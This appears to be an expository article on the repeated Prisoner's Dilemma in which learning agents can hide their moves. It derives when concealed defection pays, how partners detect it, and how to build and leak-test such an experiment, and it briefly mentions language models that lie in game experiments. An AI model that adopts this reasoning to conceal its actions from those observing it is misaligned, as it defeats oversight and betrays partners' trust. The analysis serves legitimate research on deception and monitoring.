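# Learning agents that hide their moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

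## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and agents that learn to play it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two players play round after round. Cooperation can then survive because each player sees what the other did and can retaliate against a defection by defecting in turn.

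Suppose a player can hide a move from the other player. Two programs, A and B, learn by trial and error, each trying to raise its own score. For a long time both cooperate and earn 3 points a round. Then A defects and hides the move, so A earns 5 points and B earns 0. B can't tell that A defected, because its record shows a blank for A's move and it learns its score only when the game ends, so it keeps cooperating. The extra points reinforce A's behavior, and A hides more defections. B eventually learns to do the same. In the end both programs defect and hide their moves, and each earns 1 point a round instead of 3.

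This case is only an illustration, since no published experiment appears to have given two learning agents the option of hiding their moves and found that both took it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) studies a related problem, in which learners cannot see the favours they do one another. It concludes that reciprocity becomes more complex when acts are partly or fully unobservable, because an agent cannot easily tell whether the other's cooperation will last. However, no agent in that study chooses to hide its acts, because the environment hides them. Whether two learners would end up like A and B depends on the payoffs and on how the learners respond to them.

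### One round and many rounds

The scores in the example come from the usual payoff table. The first number in each cell goes to A, the second to B.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation (5), and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff (0). Mutual cooperation pays each player R, the reward (3), and mutual defection pays each P, the punishment (1). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. For the repeated game, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that players score more by cooperating every round than by taking turns defecting on each other.

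In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same payoffs apply to B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. The temptation gain, T − R, is the extra payoff a player gets immediately by defecting on a cooperating partner, which is 2 points here.

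Repeating the game does not by itself give players a reason to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before cannot change what happens in the last, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not obviously play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in early 1950, and the colleagues did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished such a game from one with no fixed end. He described a rule for the open-ended game that theorists now call grim, which is to cooperate until the first observed defection and then defect forever.

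Grim deters defection only if players give enough weight to future rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It makes little mathematical difference whether δ represents impatience or the probability that the game continues. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses the second meaning in an experiment where language models play with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models are told that there is a 70% chance of another round, so δ = 0.7.

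Against a grim partner, a player who always cooperates collects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects openly collects T once. The partner never cooperates again, so the best the defector can get from then on is P in every round:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

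δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and open defection is worth 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and open defection about 5.4, so grim trigger does not deter open defection.

Tit-for-tat, a milder rule, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the second against 63 entrants who had all received the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to the fact that it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it. Its reputation has since declined. In a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design, it finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

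Tit-for-tat's mild punishment also makes it a weaker deterrent than grim. A player who defects on it once and then cooperates again gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in the next round, when the partner retaliates. Deterrence therefore requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3, compared with 0.5 for grim. The 70% continuation chance in the language-model experiment is only slightly above 2/3.

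Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, reached the grim threshold by studying players that learn. They considered the sixteen deterministic rules that depend only on the previous round, and asked which of them two players would keep if each in turn learned its best reply to the other. Always defecting passes at any δ, and grim passes above its threshold. "Win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, can also pass, but only if T + P < 2R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0, both sides equal 6, so it fails. Tit-for-tat fails too, although two players using it from the start are in a Nash equilibrium, because Usui and Ueda require a rule to be the best reply after every possible previous round, and after a single slip two tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other in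 turn.

All of these results assume that each player perfectly observes both moves of the previous round. The derivation of the grim threshold uses this assumption once, when the partner switches to permanent defection after seeing a defection. If the partner sees only a blank, the second sum no longer follows, and its replacement depends on how the partner responds to blanks.

### Learning from reward

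A and B learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent works out by trial and error how to maximise a numerical reward, here its payoff in each round. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose a move based on what it observes. A policy can include concealment even if nobody wrote concealment into the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, and which could end up putting things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

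One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table of numbers. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from making move a in state s. The state is whatever the learner perceives. In the simplest version of the repeated game it consists of the two moves of the previous round. Usually the learner picks the move with the highest entry for the current state, but with a small probability it moves at random. This is exploration, and without it the learner might never find out what an unfamiliar move pays. After each round it revises one entry. In the form given by Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, with δ for the discount factor, the revision is

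new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + δ × best Q in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate.

Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and the partner is grim. Both players cooperated last round, and partway through training the learner's estimated value of defecting in this state is 20. The learner defects openly and receives 5 points. The partner will now defect for ever, so the next state is worth at most 1 point a round, or a discounted total of 10. The new estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = 19.4. It has fallen even though defecting earned 5 points this round and cooperating would have earned only 3. With more such experience it would fall towards 14, far below the 30 that cooperation is worth.

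If the learner hides the same defection without a penalty, and its partner ignores blanks, the partner keeps cooperating, so the next state is still worth at least 30. The revised entry is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 30) = 21.2, and further revisions move it towards 32. This exceeds the value of steady cooperation by exactly the temptation gain.

A learner does not always learn the strategy with the highest payoff. Usui and Ueda ran Q-learning against a grim partner with payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, which put the threshold at 0.4. With δ = 0.2, the learner should have defected, but it learned grim's own rule, which cooperates with a cooperator. They attribute this to too little experience. Once the learner has defected, a grim partner never cooperates again, so in each game the learner can try defecting on a cooperator only once. All the Q-values started at zero and the learning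 rate was 0.2, so that one trial raises the value of defecting to only 1.2, while the value of cooperating rises round after round. When Usui and Ueda made the grim partner choose the wrong move one time in a hundred, its punishment was no longer permanent, so the learner got more trials and learned to defect. The same limit should apply to a profitable hidden defection, since a learner that has barely tried one has little reason to adopt it.

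Policy-gradient methods replace the table with a policy, a set of adjustable numbers (often the weights of a neural network) that determines the probability of each move. The agent plays a batch of games, choosing moves at random according to these probabilities. Training then adjusts the numbers so that moves followed by higher-than-usual total payoffs become more likely and the rest less likely. If hidden defections tend to come before high totals, they become more frequent, even though no part of the system represents a plan to deceive.

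An independent learner improves its own reward and treats its partner as part of the environment, so when the partner is also learning, the environment keeps changing. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) describe this problem and a second one in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game, so learners that reach an equilibrium may end up defecting. Even without any means of hiding their moves, pairs of selfish gradient learners typically converge to mutual defection, as *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes. An opponent-aware learner's training, by contrast, takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the partner learns.

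### What counts as hiding a move

A move is open if the partner observes it after the round. It is hidden if the player makes the partner see a blank instead. The partner can tell that something is missing, and both payoffs still depend on the hidden move. Research on deception and imperfect information covers several similar situations, but its results apply only partly here.

Lying gives the partner a false claim to believe or doubt, while a blank in place of a move gives it no claim at all. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, each player may send a short message before the two choose their moves, and the instructions for each round include the history of play. A model that promises to cooperate and then defects has lied, but its partner can see the defection by the next round and retaliate. Taylor and Bergen (2025) also tested language models for spontaneous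 deception by adding a phase of free communication to games in the style of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The card game in *Strategy Masking* (2025) is closer to hiding, because the truth may never come out. Players who claim cards they do not hold are penalized only if someone challenges them, but the other players still have a claim to judge.

Random error can enter at two points. A player may make a move it did not intend, as the instructions in the language-model experiment warn, so the partner sees a real defection that nobody chose. Or the partner may misperceive the move. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) models the second kind, with a set probability that a defection passes for cooperation. The paper mentions defectors who disguise their actions, but no player in the model controls that probability. In an experiment, raising the temptation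 gain would not change a fixed error rate, but a learner that can choose to hide its moves might hide more. Forgiving every blank is sensible when blanks are accidents, but it invites exploitation when the other player chooses them.

A player can hide who it is, or what kind of player it is, while its moves stay visible. In *Identity Concealment Games* (2021), a hostile player tries to win without revealing that it is hostile, and its behavior is compared with an average player's. Anonymity would damage cooperation in a large group, because a victim could not tell whom to punish. Two players, A and B, who stay paired for the whole game don't have this problem, because any defection B suffers must be A's.

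An agent can also hide its intentions while acting in full view. In *Learning to share and hide intentions using information regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) added a term to the agents' training objective based on how much their actions reveal about their goals. The term could encourage either revealing or hiding. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates openly for nine rounds while planning to defect in the tenth is hiding an intention. The partner sees the defection and retaliates from the eleventh round on. If the player hid the tenth move instead, the partner might guess the intention correctly but would still have no observed defection to trigger grim or tit-for-tat.

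## Setting up a game in which moves can be hidden

Each round, a player that can hide its moves decides whether to cooperate and whether to let its partner see what it did. The simplest way to program this is to merge the two decisions into one choice among four actions. In the table, c is the payoff a player gives up each time it hides a move.

| Action | Partner observes | Payoff if partner cooperates | Payoff if partner defects |
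| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open C | C | 3 | 0 |
| Open D | D | 5 | 1 |
| Hidden C | blank | 3 − c | 0 − c |
| Hidden D | blank | 5 − c | 1 − c |

The game must let players hide cooperation as well as defection, even though hiding cooperation seems useless. If players could hide only defections, the partner would know that every blank was a defection and could retaliate just as it does against open defections.

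Some designers may prefer two separate outputs, one for the move and one for hiding. If the program draws them independently, a policy can't hide its defections selectively. A policy that defects in 10% of rounds and hides its move in 10% would hide only a tenth of its defections, and nine in ten of its hidden moves would be cooperative. A policy that chooses among four actions can put any probability on hidden defection.

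Standard learning algorithms can handle the larger action set. In *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, Airiau and Sen (2006) let players announce a move before the partner chose, and treated announcing as extra actions that any algorithm for repeated games could learn to use. An earlier version, *Towards a Pareto-optimal Solution in General-Sum Games* (Sen, Airiau and Mukherjee, 2003), kept separate value tables for announced and unannounced moves. It mentions in its discussion that both agents "learn to conceal their actions" in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but gives no figures. This result doesn't show that learners would hide a past defection to escape retaliation, because the agents conceal a move only until the partner has chosen, and the partner sees it afterwards. They also have a different reason to conceal, since the partner always plays its best reply to an announced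 move and so would defect if they announced cooperation.

### What the players observe and remember

In the standard game, a policy with a one-round memory responds to four possible records: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. The new game has nine: CC, CD, CX, DC, DD, DX, XC, XD and XX, where X stands for a blank. Meulemans and colleagues describe a player in the standard game completely with five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four records. The new game needs thirty numbers, three for the first round and three for each of the nine records, because a player has four actions and their probabilities must sum to one. A learner that mostly cooperates openly will see many of these records only through exploration, so training takes longer.

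The nine records leave out whether a player cooperated or defected when it hid its move, which the player could know. Including this takes twelve records, one for each combination of the player's four actions and its three observations of the partner. Nine is the better starting point because, with twelve, A could behave differently after hiding a defection than after hiding cooperation, and B could notice the difference.

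The number of possible records grows quickly with memory length, to 81 for two rounds and 729 for three. Remembering one round can be enough for cooperation in the standard game. *Self-Play q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners trained in self-play learn win-stay, lose-shift, which requires only one round of memory. But a player that remembers one round can't distinguish a partner that hides once in fifty rounds from one that hides every time. If that matters, a running count of the partner's blanks takes less memory than a longer record.

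The policy also needs a separate input symbol for a blank. If the program codes both cooperation and a missing move as 0, B will mistake every hidden defection for cooperation. The learning rule can cause a similar problem. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that leave their beliefs about a partner unchanged after any round they could not observe. The environment in that simulation drops observations at random. If partners chose when to hide their moves, the same rule would prevent agents from ever learning to treat a blank as suspicious.

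### Paying to hide and paying to look

If hiding loses no points and the partner ignores blanks, open and hidden cooperation are equally good, and a learner may drift into hiding for no reason. A similar tie arose in the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Learning Pareto-optimal Solutions in 2x2 Conflict Games* (Airiau and Sen, 2006), where both players learned to defect and then got the same payoff whether or not they announced it. Deducting a small amount c for hiding, such as 0.1 points, breaks these ties because a learner that keeps hiding then gives up points to do so. But the deduction also discourages hiding, so it makes sense to run the game with c = 0 and with at least one positive value. The largest c at which hiding is still worthwhile depends on how the partner responds to blanks.

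The designer can also let the partner pay points to see a hidden move. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, analyzed games in which players see each other's moves accurately only if they pay after the round. They proved that sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to full cooperation however much looking costs, because they need to look only periodically. The difficulty is giving players a reason to look. A player who is sure that the partner cooperated gains nothing by checking, so under grim nobody checks in the first round, and first-round defections go unseen. In the proof's equilibria, players randomize their moves, which keeps checking worthwhile. Independent learners would probably have the same problem, since looking only loses them points while both cooperate.

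Another setting is whether the partner can see when a player looks. In *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021) varied this in a laboratory game where people moved in turn. First movers could see whether the second mover had monitored them in only some conditions. A first experiment with learners should leave looking out, because it is another learned behavior that could itself explain a change in cooperation.

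### Delaying the observation

The environment can also hide a move for d rounds and then reveal it, rather than hiding it permanently. *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko et al., 2024) formalizes this by splitting the state into a part that agents see at once and a part that they see after a fixed delay. In the paper's simulated financial market, learning traders saw past trades late, and social welfare was highest at an intermediate delay.

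In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a delay gives the experimenter a scale between open moves (d = 0) and moves that stay hidden for the whole game. Suppose that hiding is free and a grim partner ignores blanks while it waits. A player who defects every round collects T for d + 1 rounds before the punishment starts, and P after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

δ^(d+1) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right side is 0.5, grim's threshold for open moves. At δ = 0.9, the condition holds for delays of up to five rounds, where the left side is about 0.53, and fails at six, where it is about 0.48. The calculation applies only if the partner cannot see its own payoffs until it sees the hidden move. The partner's record must also have a place for moves revealed late, since a record of only the previous round would never contain them.

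### Payoffs that give the hidden move away

The easiest mistake in this design is to hide A's move but still show B its payoff. B knows its own move, so it can work out A's move from the payoff in all four outcomes.

| B's move | B's payoff | A's move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 3 | C |
| C | 0 | D |
| D | 5 | C |
| D | 1 | D |

Changing the payoff values can't hide a move, because R differs from S and T differs from P in any Prisoner's Dilemma. A player can therefore always infer its partner's move from its own move and payoff. The hiding cost doesn't prevent this either, because A's cost comes out of A's payoff, not B's, and B knows whether it paid a cost of its own.

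The mistake is easy to miss because some agents take their last reward as an input by default. In *Recursive Markov Process for Iterated Games with Markov Strategies* (2015), agents choose their moves entirely from the rewards for their last k actions, so hiding a move from them would achieve nothing. With language models, the equivalent mistake is listing the scores so far in the prompt. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses the fact that rewards can reveal moves as a defense. Its agents use their own past rewards to judge a partner whose moves they cannot see.

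The cleanest remedy is to use payoffs only in training and leave them out of the policy's input, as the baseline of Meulemans and colleagues does. Revealing payoffs only after the game ends has the same effect, provided the policy stays fixed until then. A Q-learner that updates its table after every round does not meet this condition, because the payoff from a hidden defection changes the table B uses in the next round.

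A weaker remedy is to add noise to the payoffs, as *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) did in a laboratory experiment with people. Each player's payoff depended on its own move and on a signal of the partner's move that was wrong 20% of the time. A cooperator received 32 units after a signal of cooperation and 2 after a signal of defection, while a defector received 40 or 10. The average payoffs still formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, at 34, 26, 16 and 8. To get averages of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with the same error rate, the program would give a cooperator 4 or −1 and a defector about 6.33 or −0.33.

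A noisy payoff still gives B some information about A's move. If B starts out thinking that cooperation and defection are equally likely, one low payoff raises the probability of defection to 80%. If A makes the same move twice, two low payoffs raise it to 94%. People can also use indirect clues. In one of Bao and colleagues' treatments, the signals about the two players always matched when both had made the same move, so a mismatch proved that one had defected while the other cooperated. More than half of the participants used strategies based on this clue. A learner might find such a clue too.

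With pooling, B sees only its total payoff over several rounds. This conceals when A defected, but not always how often. If B cooperated for ten rounds and received 27 points, A must have defected exactly once. The designer should not pool the two players' payoffs with each other, since that changes the game. If each player received the average of both payoffs, each would get 3 points when both cooperate, 2.5 when only one defects and 1 when both defect, so neither would have any reason to defect.

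### How a partner can still respond

A hidden defection can affect B's later behavior even if B sees neither the move nor the payoff. Within an episode (one complete game), B's policy is fixed and responds to the record, so A can avoid retaliation by hiding a defection. After the episode, training revises the policy using B's actual payoffs, including payoffs from rounds in which A hid.

Suppose B cooperates unless it saw a defection in the previous round. The table shows five rounds from a longer game in which hiding a move does not reduce a player's payoff.

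| Round | A's action | B observes | B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open C | C | Open C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Open C | C | Open C | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Hidden D | blank | Open C | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Open C | C | Open C | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Open C | C | Open C | 3 | 3 |

Because B did not retaliate against the blank, A earns 17 points, compared with 15 for cooperating throughout, and B earns 12. If A had defected openly in round 3, or if B's policy had been to retaliate against blanks, B would have defected in round 4 and each would have finished with 14.

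Suppose that B is a Q-learner, again with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Before the update, it values open cooperation at 30 after both CC and CX. The 3 points in round 2 leave the entry for CC at 30. The zero in round 3 lowers it to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) = 29.7.

That small drop applies to cooperating after CC, which was B's record at the start of round 3, so training has made B slightly less inclined to cooperate after mutual open cooperation. The blank entered the record only in round 4, when A was cooperating again and B earned 3. One isolated hidden defection therefore doesn't make B less likely to cooperate after a blank. If A hides defections for several rounds in a row, B keeps earning 0 when it cooperates after CX, so the value of cooperating there falls. Once that value drops below the value of defecting, B starts retaliating against blanks within the episode, and hiding no longer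 protects A.

Policy-gradient training, by contrast, makes cooperation less likely in the situations from rounds 1, 2 and 3, although A defected in only one of them. This is because, over these five rounds, the total from each of those three rounds onward is 3 points below normal.

B may also never stop cooperating. Suppose A hides a defection in a random fraction f of rounds and would answer any open defection by B with permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30(1 − f) to B and defecting openly is worth 14 − 4f, so cooperating is better until f exceeds about 0.62. As long as B has not learned to hide its own defections, A could exploit B in more than half of all rounds, and training would give B no reason to stop cooperating.

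*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) offers some evidence that learning from payoffs matters even without retaliation inside the game. It finds that simple Q-learners not designed to learn strategies like tit-for-tat can enter cycles with high rates of cooperation, driven by their changing estimates of each move's payoff. These cycles require agents that learn from their payoffs. Shukla and colleagues' agents revise their beliefs only from the moves they observe, so a run of zero payoffs from unseen defections would not change those beliefs.

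### A version to program

The settings below are a starting point, with no looking, no delay and a one-round memory.

1. Create two Q-learners with separate tables. Each has 40 entries, for four actions in ten situations (the nine records and the first round). Set the learning rate to 0.1.
2. After every round, continue the game with probability 0.9. Draw the game lengths in advance and use the same list in every condition, as Bao and colleagues did. The chance of stopping already makes δ = 0.9, so the update should give the end of the game a value of zero and apply no further discount. Discounting by 0.9 as well would lower the effective δ to 0.81.
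3. Give each player the record of the previous round and nothing else. Both then choose one of the four actions at the same time, exploring with probability 0.1. Exploration alone will produce hidden moves in 5% of rounds.
4. Calculate payoffs from the true moves, subtract c from any player that hid, and store the results where neither policy can read them.
5. Write C, D or a blank for each player into the next record.
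6. When the game ends, update both tables from the stored rounds, in order.
7. Run the whole experiment with c = 0 and again with c = 0.1, using several random seeds for each.

The game should be tested for leaks before training. The test uses two scripted games that are identical except for A's hidden move in round 3, which is cooperation in one and defection in the other. Every input to B's policy must be the same in both games until they end. If any input differs, B has access to the hidden move.

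For each round, the program should log the seed, the game and round numbers, both true moves, what each player observed, the payoffs before and after the hiding cost, and whether each action was exploratory. It should also save both tables at regular intervals, because they show whether B would cooperate or defect after CX and after CC, which a cooperation rate alone does not. In the laboratory experiment in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, for example, the stage game stayed fixed and people sustained cooperation whether information about past moves was perfect, noisy and public, or noisy and private, but their strategies differed across the three conditions.

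## Calculating when a hidden defection pays

Whether A gains by hiding a defection depends mostly on how B responds to a blank. A can collect the temptation gain in every round if B ignores blanks, but gains nothing by hiding if B treats every blank as a defection. The formulas and figures below cover the cases in between. Unless the text names a source, they are original calculations from the payoff table. They assume that a player already knows how its partner behaves, so they show which moves would benefit the player but not whether a learning agent would find them.

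### The value of defecting in secret

Suppose B plays grim but also reacts to blanks. After each blank, it starts defecting for good with probability q and otherwise keeps cooperating. The value of q does not depend on how many blanks came before.

A hides a defection in every round until B retaliates. From then on A defects openly, since hiding would cost c and protect nothing. Let V be the discounted total that A expects from this plan. In the current round A gets T − c. With probability q, B then defects forever and A gets P in every later round, which is worth P/(1 − δ) at the start of the next round. With probability 1 − q, B is still cooperating and A's plan is again worth V. Therefore

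V = T − c + δ[qP/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V],

and collecting the terms in V gives

V = [T − c + δqP/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − q)].

When δ = 0.9 and hiding is free, V is 50 if B ignores blanks, which is 5 points a round for as long as the game lasts. V falls to about 37.6 at q = 0.05, about 17.3 at q = 0.5, and 14 at q = 1, which is the value of open defection. Steady cooperation is worth 30 in all these cases. In the version of the game set out above, where each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, these values are A's expected points per game.

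The same formula can be written as

V = P/(1 − δ) + (T − c − P) / [1 − δ(1 − q)].

A gets at least the mutual-defection payoff in every round, plus a bonus of 4 points (less c) in each round before B turns against it. The expected discounted value of the bonus shrinks each round by the factor δ(1 − q) instead of δ, because A may lose the bonus in any round. At q = 0.05 the factor is 0.855. *Time and Punishment* (Davis, 1988) models crime in a similar way. It discounts a criminal's income, which lasts until detection, at a rate that depends on how often the criminal offends.

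The formula slightly overstates V, but only when A loses points for each round it hides (c > 0). It assumes A stops hiding as soon as B turns against it. Because the players move simultaneously, A finds out one round late and loses another c points for nothing. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, correcting this lowers V by about 0.3 points at q = 0.05 and 0.8 at q = 0.5.

### Comparing hidden defection with the alternatives

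Suppose A is going to defect whatever happens, and is only deciding whether to hide. If it hides this round's defection and defects openly in the next, it pays c now. With probability 1 − q, B is still cooperating next round, so A gets T there instead of P. Hiding therefore beats open defection when

c < δ(1 − q)(T − P).

Comparing V with the value of open defection, T + δP/(1 − δ), gives the same inequality. If hiding is free, any q below 1 is enough, as long as δ is above zero.

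Hidden defection beats cooperation when V is greater than R/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ(1 − q) and rearranging gives

T − R − c > qδ(R − P) / (1 − δ).

The left side is the temptation gain minus the hiding cost. The right side is the expected loss, since with probability q player A will get P instead of R in every later round. With δ = 0.9 and c = 0, the inequality is 2 > 18q, so A gains by hiding as long as q is below about 0.11. A does better by cooperating if its partner retaliates against as few as one blank in eight.

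| δ | c | V at q = 0.05 | V at q = 0.5 | Cooperation | Open defection | Hiding beats cooperation if q is below | Hiding beats open defection if q is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 | 37.6 | 17.3 | 30 | 14 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 30.7 | 15.5 | 30 | 14 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

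At δ = 0.6, open defection still earns less than cooperation, so grim would deter it. But hidden defection pays even if B retaliates against 60% of blanks, because A gives less weight to the later rounds in which B punishes it. A hiding cost of 1 point halves the break-even q at either value of δ, since it halves the net gain. At a cost of 2 points, which equals the temptation gain, hidden defection can't beat cooperation even if B ignores all blanks. The 0.1-point cost that breaks ties between open and hidden cooperation only lowers the break-even q from 0.111 to 0.106 at δ = 0.9.

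These thresholds depend heavily on how harshly grim punishes. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat and, with probability q, answers a blank by defecting once. A hides one defection and then cooperates openly. The earlier deterrence condition for tit-for-tat applies with δq in place of δ, so if hiding is free, the defection pays when q < (T − R)/[δ(R − S)]. At δ = 0.9 the break-even q is 0.74, almost seven times the figure for grim. An experimenter who wants to know whether hiding pays against a trained partner therefore has to measure both how often the partner retaliates and for how long.

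Other work has reached similar thresholds. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) gives an exact condition for a trigger rule that detects defection with a fixed probability. The condition matches the comparison with cooperation above when c = 0, and Dasdan verified it in the proof checker Lean. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (2013) studies whole populations in which individuals help others according to their reputations and some cheat, hoping to go unnoticed. If the chance of discovery is below the cost of helping divided by its benefit, the population ends in full defection. When helping costs half as much as the benefit to the recipient, for example, cheating must be discovered more than half of the time to prevent this. That threshold contains no discount factor, so its size isn't comparable with 0.11.

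### Who has a reason to hide

A player with δ = 0 gives no weight to anything after the current round, including retaliation. Against a cooperator it gets 5 points by defecting openly and 5 − c by hiding the defection, so it will defect but has no reason to hide, whatever q is. Hiding is useful to a player that wants the temptation gain but also gives weight to later punishment.

However, if B is at all suspicious, a very patient player has too much to lose by hiding a defection. The table shows the largest hiding cost at which hiding is still worthwhile when q = 0.1. A player hides only if hiding is better than both alternatives, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

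| δ | Most worth paying instead of defecting openly | Most worth paying instead of cooperating | Highest cost at which the player hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.91 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.16 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.24 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 3.42 | none | none |

The willingness to pay for hiding peaks at δ = 0.5, the threshold at which grim begins to deter open defection. This holds for any q below 1, because open defection and cooperation are worth the same at that threshold. Players below the threshold would otherwise defect openly, so hiding only postpones retaliation. Players above it would otherwise cooperate, so they weigh the temptation gain against the risk of losing a partnership that they value more as δ rises.

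Patience protects cooperation only if B is at least a little suspicious. If q = 0, hidden defection beats cooperation whenever c is below 2, no matter how patient A is. If q is positive, the break-even value falls from 0.11 at δ = 0.9 to about 0.05 at δ = 0.95 and 0.01 at δ = 0.99. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a much more general result about this trade-off. In any equilibrium of the games they study, a player's gain from deviating can be no larger than

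√[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance],

where detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the possible observations. Weak monitoring can therefore support cooperation if players are patient enough, but undetectable deviations leave nothing for patience to multiply. Their theorem assumes that every observation is possible after every action. In the hidden-move game an observed C rules out defection, so the bound does not carry over directly, although q and δ/(1 − δ) also enter the comparison with cooperation as a product.

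*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes how harsher penalties in law enforcement discourage violations but also encourage people who still commit them to spend more on avoiding detection. The same happens here if the designer lowers P from 1 to −1, and S from 0 to −2 to keep the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the advantage of hidden defection over cooperation when hiding is free shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.4. But a player that will defect anyway would now give up as many as 5.1 points to hide a defection, compared with 3.4 before.

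Doubling q to 0.1, with the original payoffs, does better on both counts. It cuts the advantage of hidden defection over cooperation to 1.1 points and slightly lowers the number of points a committed defector would give up to hide, from 3.4 to 3.2. Davis similarly found that raising the probability of detection is more likely to deter crime than a comparable rise in penalties. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that more punishment or enforcement may not reduce crime if offenders can respond with more avoidance. That can't happen in the hidden-move game as described, because A has only one way to hide, for a fixed number of points. It might happen if A could give up more points for better concealment.

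### What a blank comes to mean

The calculation so far treats q as fixed, but a sensible partner would base q on what blanks usually hide. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who can reveal or withhold the quality of their goods. Their central result, the unravelling argument, is that every seller with anything good to show will reveal it.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) turned the argument into a simple game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or reports nothing. The receiver guesses the number, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher. A sender with a 5 should report it, since silence can only lower the guess. A receiver who understands this knows that silence means 4 or less, so a sender with a 4 should report too. The same reasoning continues down to 1, so the receiver should respond to silence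 by guessing 1.

The argument for the hidden-move game takes only one step. Open cooperation earns A at least as much as hidden cooperation, and strictly more if hiding carries a penalty or B is at all suspicious. If A does hide its move, it always does better to defect, because B sees the same blank either way and defection earns A 2 points more if B cooperates and 1 point more if B defects. A player who chooses the best available action would therefore never hide cooperation. A chooses the move it hides, unlike a seller, who may be stuck with a poor product.

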